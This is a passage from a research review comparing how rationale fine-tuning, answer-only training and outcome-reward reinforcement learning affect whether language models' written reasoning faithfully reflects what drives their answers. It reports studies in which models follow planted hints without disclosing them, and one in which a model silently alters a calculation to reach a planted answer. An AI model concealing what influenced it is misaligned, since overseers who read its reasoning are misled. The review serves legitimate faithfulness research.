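| Own rationales, correct answers only | 0.60 | 61 | 0.43 | 46 | 0.32 | 65 |
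| Own rationales, unfiltered | 0.62 | 57 | 0.49 | 46 | 0.29 | 65 |

The model trained on filtered rationales relied on its reasoning slightly less than the answer-only model on AQuA and TruthfulQA, and slightly more on LogiQA. Each score has a margin of 0.02 or 0.03. The margins on the accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of about 100 questions, and with so few questions, chance could easily produce gaps of 0.03 to 0.05.

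Answer-only training also left GPT-3.5's faithfulness scores close to where they started, which agrees with what Lobo and colleagues found for the same model. The most surprising result was on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose by 19 points and the faithfulness score rose slightly. The accuracy gain shows that the training taught the model something about these questions, but if it had done so by strengthening a direct route from question to answer, the faithfulness score should have fallen.

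On AQuA and LogiQA, Ley and colleagues report that some of the rationale-based methods that improved GPT-3.5's faithfulness left Llama-3-8B less faithful than answer-only training did. Lobo and colleagues found that answer-only training made the same model less faithful on medical and commonsense questions. These findings can both be true, since rationale training might lower faithfulness even further, but neither supports the idea that training on self-generated rationales protects Llama's faithfulness.

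On LogiQA, training on unfiltered rationales produced a higher score than training on filtered ones (0.49 against 0.43). The difference is no larger than the noise, and on TruthfulQA the filtered rationales produced a slightly higher score. If the LogiQA difference is real, the filter's tendency to remove hard questions could explain it.

The comparison has two weaknesses besides its size. The filter probably left the rationale version with fewer questions, since GPT-3.5 gets about 40% of AQuA and more than half of LogiQA wrong. The score also rises when a model becomes less sure of its answers before it has seen the steps, whether or not it makes better use of the steps.

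### Self-training compared with no training

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of plain self-training, but they defined faithfulness differently. They sampled Qwen3-4B's solutions to maths problems and fine-tuned the model for one round on the correct ones. To score a chain, they had a strong language model identify which earlier steps each step logically follows from. They then measured how much Qwen3-4B's prediction of a step changes when it can see only those supporting steps. The score is the share of the model's dependence on earlier reasoning that the supporting steps do not account for.

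For example, "Together they have 5 + 2 = 7" follows from "Ben has 5 − 3 = 2 cards". If the model's prediction of the total also depended on an unrelated remark in between, the chain's logic would misrepresent what the model used. The score also reflects some hidden influences. When Liu and colleagues gave a larger Qwen model the answer and told it not to mention this, the score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

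After self-training, the score for the whole chain rose from 17.3% to 19.8% on MATH, a change of nearly three standard errors, while accuracy rose from 75.7% to 78.2%. On the harder Omni-MATH-2 problems, the whole-chain score stayed at about 22%. On MATH, the share of this dependence that fell on steps that do not lead to the answer also rose, from 13.3% to 16.8%.

One round of correctness-filtered training improved the answers and, if anything, made the reasoning slightly less faithful by this measure. Liu and colleagues did not train an answer-only version, so the apparent drop in faithfulness could be a side effect of any fine-tuning on these problems.

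### LIFT and its answer-only baseline

Swaroop and colleagues' method, LIFT, produces much larger differences, but its training data are quite different from STaR's. LIFT uses the step-replacement test both to create the data and to score the model.

The replacements come from a collection of about 350,000 statements, of which 100,000 are equations such as "143 − 61 = 82" and the rest are facts such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". Software sorts the statements into 5,000 groups by meaning, finds the group closest to the step it is replacing, and picks the statement in that group least like the step. The model rewrites this statement in the step's style and continues from there. In Ana and Ben's problem, "Ben has 5 − 3 = 2 cards" might become "143 − 61 = 82", and the model might then write "Together they have 5 + 82 = 87".

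Swaroop and colleagues built the training set by sampling one chain for each of 1,000 questions from six datasets and replacing each step in turn. They dropped the altered chains with extreme scores and trained on the rest. The loss covers only the text after the replaced step, so the model does not learn to write irrelevant facts. It learns to continue as the altered chain did, and higher-scoring chains get more weight. The loss also penalizes moving too far from the original model.

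The table compares LIFT with the baseline. Scores are the average fall in the log-probability of the answer, and accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Dataset | Baseline score | LIFT score | Baseline accuracy | LIFT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87 | 86 |
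| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77 | 84 |

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, replacing a step divides the probability of the original answer by about 1.8 in the baseline and by about 3.8 after LIFT. The relative gains are largest on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, but the baseline effects there are very small. Mistral's factor rises from 1.07 to about 2, a tenfold increase in its logarithm. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's 9-point fall on GSM8K is larger than chance would normally produce with 480 test questions.

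The paper describes its baseline in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal. In the description of the method and the caption to the results chart, the baseline is a model fine-tuned on 3,000 questions with only their final answers. In the discussion of the results, it is the "base model", which would normally mean the model before any fine-tuning. The first reading is more likely because it comes from the description of what the researchers did. However, the Qwen3-8B baseline got only 40% of the yes-or-no questions right without a chain of thought, which is odd for a model trained on 500 answers to such questions. Badly formatted answers could explain the low score.

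If the baseline is the answer-only model, the table has no scores for the model before fine-tuning. The gap could then come from LIFT raising reliance, answer-only training lowering it, or both. The training sets also differ in size and question mix, since the answer-only set has 500 questions from each of the six datasets, while LIFT draws 1,000 at random from all six together and makes several altered chains from each question.

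Another concern is that LIFT trains the model on the kind of change that the main test makes. The model learns to let an irrelevant statement alter the rest of its chain, and the test gives higher scores for doing so. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also used tests that LIFT doesn't train for directly. When they cut Qwen3-8B's GSM8K chains short instead of replacing steps, LIFT still raised the score from 3.47 to 4.66. When they replaced a step and left the later ones alone, LIFT raised it from 0.43 to 0.75.

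These results make it less likely that LIFT only taught the model to pass one test. However, truncation makes the model answer from incomplete reasoning, and the baseline was trained on a very similar task, answering with no reasoning. This training may explain part of the gap.

A higher score may also not always be better. One test question describes a music genre called happy hardcore, states that funerals are sombre, and asks whether it would be unusual to play the music at one. Before LIFT, replacing any step of Qwen3-4B's reasoning had no effect on its answer, which Swaroop and colleagues take as a sign that the answer was fixed in advance. After LIFT, replacing a step made the answer about 20 times less likely. But the question contains every fact needed, so a careful reader would ignore an irrelevant sentence and still say yes. A model that an irrelevant sentence can mislead may rely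 more on its reasoning, but it is also less robust.

LIFT's most useful evidence about training on answers comes from a smaller experiment that keeps the same rows and changes only the weight on the final answer. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the score was 3.14 with no weight on the answer, 1.81 with half the usual weight and 1.33 with the full weight. Accuracy rose from 39% to 82% and then 87%. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the score was lower with the full weight than with none.

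How LIFT builds its rows may explain much of this. When an altered chain has a high enough score, the software appends the correct answer. A row can therefore contain "Together they have 5 + 82 = 87" followed by "Answer: 7", which trains the model to disregard what it has just written. Ordinary answer-only rows contain no misleading chain to disregard, so the effect may be weaker with them. Some lucky guesses in a STaR training set do pair a correct answer with reasoning that leads to a different one.

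LIFT selects chains by how much replacing a step disturbs them, and it does not filter for correct reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that training designed to increase reliance on the chain can beat answer-only training on tests of that reliance. It provides little evidence about STaR-style training, which is not designed to increase reliance.

### Explanations computed from the model's behaviour

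Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) made a better-matched comparison in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, but they studied short explanations that follow the answer. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2. The models classified the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), the logical relation between two sentences (SNLI) and the topic of news headlines (AGNews).

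To construct an explanation, the researchers hid each word of the input in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's prediction. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". The explanation named the word, rewrote the text with the word blanked out, or replaced it with a word that should reverse the prediction. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these explanations and another on the correct labels.

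These explanations depend on the model's behavior, but they are not self-generated rationales because the model did not write them. They are kept whether the model's prediction was right or wrong, since explanations of either are equally useful here.

An explanation counts as faithful if making the change it describes really does alter the prediction. The table gives the percentage that passed.

| Explanation | Task | 7B, no training | 7B, labels | 7B, explanations | 13B, no training | 13B, labels | 13B, explanations |
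|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | Sentiment140 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 14.1 | 25.5 |
| | SNLI | 19.9 | 16.1 | 45.7 | 17.7 | 18.2 | 29.9 |
| | AGNews | 24.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 9.9 | 28.1 |
| Blank it out | Sentiment140 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 27.1 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| | SNLI | 24.4 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 30.6 |
| | AGNews | 23.7 | 13.6 | 32.3 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 26.5 |
| Replace it | Sentiment140 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 27.0 | 59.5 |
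| | SNLI | 7.6 | 7.9 | 17.0 | 24.3 | 21.6 | 19.2 |
| | AGNews | 8.7 | 3.5 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 41.7 |

Training on explanations led to higher scores than training on labels in 16 of the 18 cases. It led to lower scores than no training in three cases: naming the word for AGNews with the 7B model, and blanking out or replacing the word for SNLI with the 13B model. Training on labels lowered the score in 12 cases, and on AGNews it cut every score by about half.

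Answer-only training may have lowered the faithfulness score by making predictions harder to change, even if the explanations did not become less faithful. The 7B model's accuracy on AGNews rose from 75% to 90% after training on labels. A more accurate classifier can often draw on several words, so removing one does not change its prediction, even if the explanation names the most important word. This may have lowered the highest score that any explanation could get.

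Doi and colleagues provide a rough upper limit for the untrained models. On Sentiment140, hiding the single most influential word changed the 7B model's prediction for 34% of tweets. Because there are only two labels, hiding any other word would not do much better. The model trained on explanations reached 30%, close to that limit. A similar limit for the models trained on labels would show whether their explanations got worse or their predictions became harder to change.

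Explanation training can have the reverse problem. After the 7B model was trained to name influential words, its accuracy on AGNews fell from 75% to 53%, and less certain predictions are easier to change. This makes its gain on AGNews less convincing than its gain on Sentiment140, where accuracy rose from 74% to 80% and the score for naming influential words more than doubled.

The improvement also carried over to other datasets to some extent. A 13B model trained to name words in tweets improved at this task by 7 points on SNLI and 4 points on AGNews. Doi and colleagues warn that their method would be hard to extend to chains of thought, because every step would have to influence the later steps as well as the answer.

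### Traces written by other models

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between training on reasoning and training on bare answers in *From Evidence to Judgment*. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents that may conflict or lack the answer. The model trained with reasoning judges each document, then describes how the documents agree or disagree before answering or refusing. Other language models supplied the judgements in the training traces by weighted vote, so these rationales come from outside the trained model.

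For comparison, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 862 examples with the trace removed. The table gives the results, in percent, for prompts that contained only a brief instruction.

| Measure | Llama, answers only | Llama, with traces | Qwen, answers only | Qwen, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that were justified | 69.6 | 88.2 | 66.9 | 86.5 |
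| Claims supported by a cited document | 71.8 | 85.7 | 68.3 | 83.8 |
| Answers that commit to the correct conclusion | 69.6 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

The two versions are fairly well matched, although the one trained with traces had 27 or 48 extra examples and up to 29% more training rows. Some of those rows trained the model on only one part of the task, such as judging the documents. The gap therefore reflects the whole training recipe, though writing a trace is the main part of it.

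These measures check whether the documents support an answer and whether a refusal was appropriate. They don't test faithfulness, because a model could do well on both while ignoring its own trace. Mishra and colleagues came closest to testing whether the models relied on their traces when they gave the trained models correct judgements of every document. The share of supported claims rose by about 5 points on average, so the answers did respond to this kind of information. But the decision whether to answer or refuse hardly changed, even though the models' own judgements of the documents were wrong 13% to 26% of the time. Those decisions were already at least 93% accurate, which left little room for improvement, but the result gives no evidence that they depended on the written judgements.

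### A cleaner comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of putting a self-generated rationale between the question and the answer. A cleaner experiment would start with a single model and sample rationales from it without hints. Researchers would train one copy on the rationales that pass the correctness filter and another on only the answers to the same questions, so that the copies don't also differ in which questions they were trained on. They would then test both copies and the original model.

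Another copy of the model could train on the same rationales with the answer placed first, so that its answers could not depend on the steps during training. If its reliance on the steps later fell as much as the answer-only copy's, training to write rationales would not be enough to preserve that reliance, and the order would matter. A copy trained on unfiltered rationales would show the filter's effect, as in Ley and colleagues' experiment.

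The copies of the model could receive the same number of updates but not the same amount of training text, because the rationales make up most of the longer rows. Repeating the training at several learning rates would help separate the effect of the data's format from the effect of changing the model more.

The test questions should be ones that no copy of the model can solve without written steps, such as Xin's box-swap puzzle. The researchers should also check that the copy trained only on answers still writes complete chains of reasoning. Before altering a chain, they should remove the line that states the answer, or they may only measure whether the model copies that line. For tests with planted cues, they should compare the copies on questions where the cue changes every copy's answer.

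If Ley and colleagues used about 100 questions per dataset, a study comparing the two kinds of training would need roughly 400 to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 in their score. It would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

Such an experiment could distinguish between explanations that current results leave open. If answer-only training lowers reliance by strengthening a direct route, reliance should fall sharply on easy questions and barely change on puzzles that no copy can solve directly. If it also fell on those puzzles, that would suggest the training had damaged the reasoning itself. If lucky guesses in the filtered data weaken reliance, training on yes-or-no questions should weaken it more than training on problems with open numerical answers, where few guesses pass the filter.

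## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Developers usually train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model trains on reasoning it wrote itself, as in STaR, but the data contain only correct answers and no rationales to imitate, as in answer-only fine-tuning. Software compares the model's final answer with the answer key and returns a reward, typically 1 or 0, which is the only feedback the model gets on its reasoning during this training.

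### How the reward reaches the reasoning

A common version of the method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, use in their experiments. The model writes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

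Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. Every token in an attempt, in both the reasoning and the answer, gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the problem about Ana and Ben's cards. The first is the textbook derivation, the second appeals to how such puzzles usually turn out, the third contains the false sum 5 + 3 = 7, and the fourth concludes that 5 + 3 = 8. Only the fourth gives the wrong final answer, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Every token in the first three attempts therefore gets an advantage of 0.58, and every token in the fourth gets −1.73.

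Two of these attempts open with the false line "Ben has 3 cards". Training pushes that line up by 0.58 in one and down by 1.73 in the other, so it becomes less likely overall. An outcome reward can therefore improve reasoning without checking it, because steps that often precede wrong answers lose probability. But the derivation and the appeal to habit become more likely by the same amount, whether or not the model used them to reach 7.

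As with the exact gradient behind STaR, the reward on average neither encourages nor discourages text that makes no difference to the answer, so it doesn't remove a decorative rationale that the model already tends to write. If all four attempts had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question, whereas a correctness filter would have kept all four as training data. Outcome rewards therefore put less weight than a filter does on the questions a model finds easiest, which should help to preserve reliance.

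### When a correct answer requires informative reasoning

Fan and colleagues worked out when an outcome reward should make reasoning informative. Their model is a judge. It reads someone else's solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole. Only the verdict earns a reward. They prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

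The left side is the information the written thoughts Z carry about which steps are valid (Y), beyond what the model's internal state R held before it wrote anything. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the correct verdict D before writing, given R. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty implied by the judge's final error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even after learning which steps were valid.

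Suppose the judge starts with no idea of the verdict (1 bit of uncertainty) and ends up wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits). If the last term is 0.1, the thoughts must carry at least 0.61 bits about the steps. If the judge could already give the verdict with 95% accuracy before writing, the right side becomes −0.1, which guarantees nothing. An outcome reward therefore forces the thoughts to be informative only where the model can't get the answer without them.

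Rewarding the verdict alone raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100. When the model had to give its labels without writing any reasoning, the gain was only 0.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at verdicts, but its score for finding wrong steps peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without properly checking the steps.

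The bound concerns information about the solution being judged. It does not require the thoughts to mention everything that influenced the verdict, so it has little bearing on disclosure.

### Flawed steps behind correct answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison of rewards for answers and for reasoning. It predates GRPO and measured whether the reasoning was valid. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two main ways. Outcome-based training used a version of STaR with 96 attempts per problem, which they call reinforcement learning. Process-based training had the model imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, so every step was a target.

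The two models gave almost equally accurate answers, with error rates of 23.5% for outcome-based training and 22.3% for process-based training, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions that reached the correct answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. These figures are noisy because the annotators often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only solutions that both annotators marked as flawed, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting those that at least one did.

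In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, but included the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". The annotators counted the solution as flawed because that sentence is nonsense. The solution may still be a fairly faithful record of the model's reasoning, since the two multiplications could well be how it got to 12.

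Uesato and colleagues also found a way to get better steps from outcome labels. They trained a separate reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the correct answer. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcomes only 77%. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier than working out the answer. When this reward model picked the solutions to train on, the share of correct answers with flawed steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the reward model also picking the final solution in both cases. They warn that mathematics may be a favourable case, because wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers.

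Rewarding the steps directly doesn't always produce sounder reasoning either. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO. Rewarding each step that matched the reference solution led to 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for an outcome reward. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 10 of the step-rewarded model's chains (22%) were logically well formed, compared with 18 (40%) for the outcome-rewarded model and 56% before training. The paper's abstract claims the opposite, that step validity was higher with the step reward than with the outcome reward. The sample is small, and the step-rewarded model wrote much longer chains, which gave it more chances to contradict itself.

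### Whether the answer still depends on the steps

The best evidence about reliance comes from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks, such as small sudokus and matrix rotations, and tested it before and after training. They measured reliance with a truncation test much like Ley and colleagues', in which a score of 0 means that cutting the chain never changes the probability of the answer. To measure how complete the reasoning is for a reader, they removed any statement of the answer, asked another model to answer from the remaining text alone, and checked whether also seeing the question would change its reply.

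Reliance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Completeness fell on 17. On a geometry task, training led to chains with concrete slopes, line equations and an intersection, and both scores rose. On a matrix-transformation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.

Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately, in effect answer-only training by reinforcement. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this model was about 5 points more accurate, on average, than the one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate. Outcome rewards thus preserved the model's reliance on its reasoning mainly where reasoning improved accuracy. Elsewhere, the training made the model better at reaching the answer directly,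 though it still wrote some text first, which is broadly consistent with the argument about answer-only fine-tuning.

The model also tended to keep relying on its reasoning steps on tasks where it had done so before training (a rank correlation of 0.40). For eight tasks with reliance scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning from o3-mini, a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. After 64 such examples, training with the same outcome reward raised reliance to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples. The reward could strengthen a useful way of reasoning that the model already had, but it did not produce one by itself.

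Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach a much more favourable conclusion, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning steps. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, removing a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and more than 90% of the time for two DeepSeek-R1 models. The rate was below 10% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

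Several things weaken this conclusion. The study compares finished models that differ in size, data and other ways. Grok-4's developer has not said how the model was trained, so the study infers from its behavior that its reasoning mode lacked reinforcement learning, which makes the argument partly circular. Nemotron-Ultra, which the study also puts outside the reinforcement-learning group, scored 89% on GSM8K. The DeepSeek models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the same sizes as the versions DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other models on R1's reasoning. If these are the same models, their scores are evidence about supervised training on reasoning, not about outcome rewards.

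In the sentiment task, which was to label film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 88% of the time. A model that answered at random would change its label only about half the time. The higher rate suggests another cause, such as replies that the software could not read as either label. Basu and Chakraborty interpret it as a sign that every step was necessary. Their ranking of models may still hold, but the size of the gap between models deserves little trust.

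A change of a few points in a single training run may be due to chance, which is a problem for nearly all of this work, including the comparisons of one model before and after training. When *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated training with an accuracy-only reward from three random seeds, the runs differed from one another more than the reward schemes did. On average, the accuracy-only reward changed the measures of faithfulness little.

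### Whether the reasoning mentions what swayed the answer

An outcome reward gives a model no direct incentive to hide an influence, because two responses with the same answer earn the same reward even if only one mentions that a hint in the prompt led to that answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* contrasts this with reward models that score the whole response, as in much training on human preferences. Such a reward model cannot detect that a hint changed the answer, so it may treat the mention of the hint as an error or give a higher score to a response that sounds more confident.

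Chua and Evans tested this by having GPT-4o rate how well responses followed instructions. They compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one disclosed the cue. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the response that didn't disclose the cue in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model wrote them. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a substitute for the reward models that companies use.

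Their main result fits this account. When a prompt stated that a Stanford professor favoured one option and the model switched to it, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without the reasoning training, did so 7% of the time. Reasoning models from Qwen and Google reached 47% and 68%, while the best non-reasoning model reached 13%.

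The advantage depended heavily on the cue. When the prompt contained a long argument for one option, R1 described the argument's influence 34% of the time. When the experimenters put an unusual answer in the model's own earlier turn and asked it to reconsider, the rate fell to 6%. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the rate was close to 0% for every model. Part of the advantage could come from length, because reasoning models wrote chains two to five times as long, and a model that writes down more of its deliberation will probably also write down more of what influenced it. Length could still matter even though the judge counted only descriptions of the cue's effect, not bare mentions, and the advantage held for most cues after a correction for false positives.

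It is also unclear whether the outcome reward caused the difference, because R1's training included some reward modelling too. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's reasoning. That model disclosed the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama model almost never did. Supervised training on suitable text can evidently produce most of the gain.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tracked disclosure during outcome training. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the training improved faithfulness at first, but faithfulness then levelled off well short of full disclosure, even with more training of the same kind.

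Dhoot compared four public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3, one each from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Each checkpoint answered each of 100 multiple-choice questions 20 times, with a wrong answer planted in a block of metadata above the question. The pretrained model could often answer these questions correctly without the planted answer.

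After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the planted answer in nearly a fifth of its attempts and concealed the answer's influence in 43% of those cases, the lowest concealment rate of any stage. After preference training, it concealed the influence in more than half of such cases. Reinforcement learning made the model less likely to follow the planted answer but hardly changed how often it concealed the influence when it did.

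The way the model concealed it also changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often derived the correct answer, noted that it didn't match the metadata, and gave the planted answer anyway. After preference training, it would change a constant or drop a minus sign without saying so, so that the calculation produced the planted answer. Chua and Evans's argument predicts this pattern if people or graders prefer confident derivations to open doubt. The evidence comes from one family of models and one cue, though a smaller test on another dataset showed a similar trend.

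### Whether the reasoning and the answer agree

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark that produced the result critics of outcome rewards cite most readily, sets two conditions for faithful reasoning. The first is stance consistency, which requires the reasoning, any explanation after it and the final answer to support the same conclusion, unless a later part openly identifies what was wrong with an earlier one. The second is causal influence, which the researchers test by starting the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer, letting the model continue, and checking whether its later reasoning or final answer changes. A model passes on a question only if its output is stance-consistent both with and without the inserted argument, and the argument changes its later reasoning or final answer.

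The benchmark has 7,186 questions in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. Across twelve reasoning models, about half of the outputs failed. The most common reason was inconsistency after the insertion, followed by lack of influence.

To study training, Han and colleagues compared versions of two models. The table gives the percentage of questions each version passed, with the share of usable questions in brackets. The researchers left out questions where the inserted argument supported the answer the model would have given anyway.

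| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 59.3 (69%) | 65.9 (42%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 (74%) | 61.4 (70%) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 (54%) | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 (72%) | 50.9 (73%) |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning coincided with a drop of 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards depend on format and correctness but not coherence. To support this, they applied a publicly available reward for step-by-step formatting to the outputs of four models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Inconsistent outputs received slightly higher rewards than consistent ones (0.67 versus 0.63).

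The drop for Olmo may not come from reinforcement learning alone. Dhoot's sequence of OLMo-3 checkpoints includes preference training between the supervised and reinforcement learning stages. Han and colleagues label their last version only as supervised fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning, but if it is the final release of that sequence, the 10-point drop reflects both preference training and reinforcement learning. In that case, the evidence against outcome rewards comes mainly from MiMo, where reinforcement learning without the supervised stage led to a drop of less than a point.

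The score could also penalize a model that training has made better at catching mistakes. Suppose a model normally answers 7 to the question about Ana and Ben, and the researchers start its reasoning with "Ben has 3 cards, so together they have 8". If the model goes along with this and answers 8, it passes. If it answers 7 without mentioning the error, it fails for inconsistency, which is reasonable because the written reasoning leads to 8. But if it points out the error and returns to 7, it also seems to fail under a literal reading of the definition, because neither its conclusion nor its answer differs from the original. MiMo's results may reflect this problem. After both stages of training, it passed on 86% of the legal questions but only 7% of the mathematical ones, where outcome training should have made it strongest. The version with reinforcement learning alone passed on 34% of the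 mathematical questions.

This also affects the benchmark's finding that accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. After allowing for differences between models and between tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between the two (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). Accuracy can't replace the faithfulness score, but a strong positive correlation was never likely, because a model can pass by following a planted error to a wrong answer.

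Models that reason about images show a similar decline. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used a language model to rate the faithfulness of such models' reasoning at several points during reinforcement learning. The ratings often fell, even on ordinary inputs.

### How much of the conflict remains

Some of these findings seem to conflict only because the studies use "faithfulness" for different properties. A model could readily mention a professor's opinion, as R1 does, and also correct a planted error without saying so, as the later versions of MiMo and Olmo may do. The first behaviour raises its disclosure score, and the second lowers its RFEval score. The flawed steps in Uesato and colleagues' study are compatible with either behaviour because they concern validity. Disagreements about reliance and disclosure remain even after the studies are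 sorted by property.

| Property | Study | Comparison | Result for outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Uesato and colleagues | Two ways of training one model | More flawed steps than with human-written solutions |
| Reliance | Yu and colleagues | One model before and after, by task | Fell on 19 of 40 tasks |
| Reliance | Basu and Chakraborty | Different finished models | Much higher |
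| Disclosure | Chua and Evans | Different finished models | Much higher for most cues |
| Disclosure | Chen, Benton and colleagues | One training process over time | Rose, then levelled off |
| Disclosure | Dhoot | Successive checkpoints of one model | Little change |
| Stance consistency | Han and colleagues | Versions of two models | Lower after a supervised stage |

The large improvements come from comparisons between finished models, which differ in many ways besides the reward. Studies that follow a single model find smaller or mixed effects, and they are better evidence of what the reward does.

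The results on disclosure may be easier to reconcile than those on reliance. If outcome training improves disclosure early and then stops helping, a study should find a large gain when it starts with a model that hardly writes out its deliberation. OLMo-3 learned to reason at length and express uncertainty from supervised examples before its outcome training began, so a study of that last stage would find little gain. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the Llama model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning shows that a model can pick up the habit before any outcome reward applies.

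How much a model relies on its written steps probably depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the stage of training. Yu and colleagues' results and Fan and colleagues' bound both suggest that outcome rewards keep the answer dependent on those steps when the model needs them, but do little to preserve that dependence when it doesn't. The high scores that Basu and Chakraborty report on GSM8K are compatible with this, but their high score for o4-mini on film reviews is not, unless it is an artefact of the test.

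## Training that selects or rewards faithful reasoning

Correctness filters and outcome rewards both score reasoning only by its final answer. A third option still trains on the model's own reasoning but also scores it on a test of faithfulness. LIFT, for example, trains on chains that change when one of their steps changes. Other methods choose which chains to train on, alter the loss, or use the test as a reward. Most of these methods raise the score they target, but it is harder to tell whether the reasoning has become more faithful or the model has only become better at the test.

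### Early attempts

The earliest of these methods aimed to make a model's answer depend on the rationale. In PINTO (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a large model with fixed parameters writes a rationale, and a smaller model learns to answer from the question and the rationale. An extra loss trains the smaller model to answer less confidently when the rationale has been damaged. A model that ignored the rationale would be equally confident either way, so this loss penalises ignoring it. However, the rationale is not self-generated, because the larger model writes it.

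FRODO (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) also divides the work between two modules. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), one module learns to prefer valid reasoning chains to chains with deliberate errors or irrelevant content, and the other learns to make its answer depend on the chain. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues object that this doesn't train a model to disclose what influenced it. Preferring valid chains also conflates validity with faithfulness.

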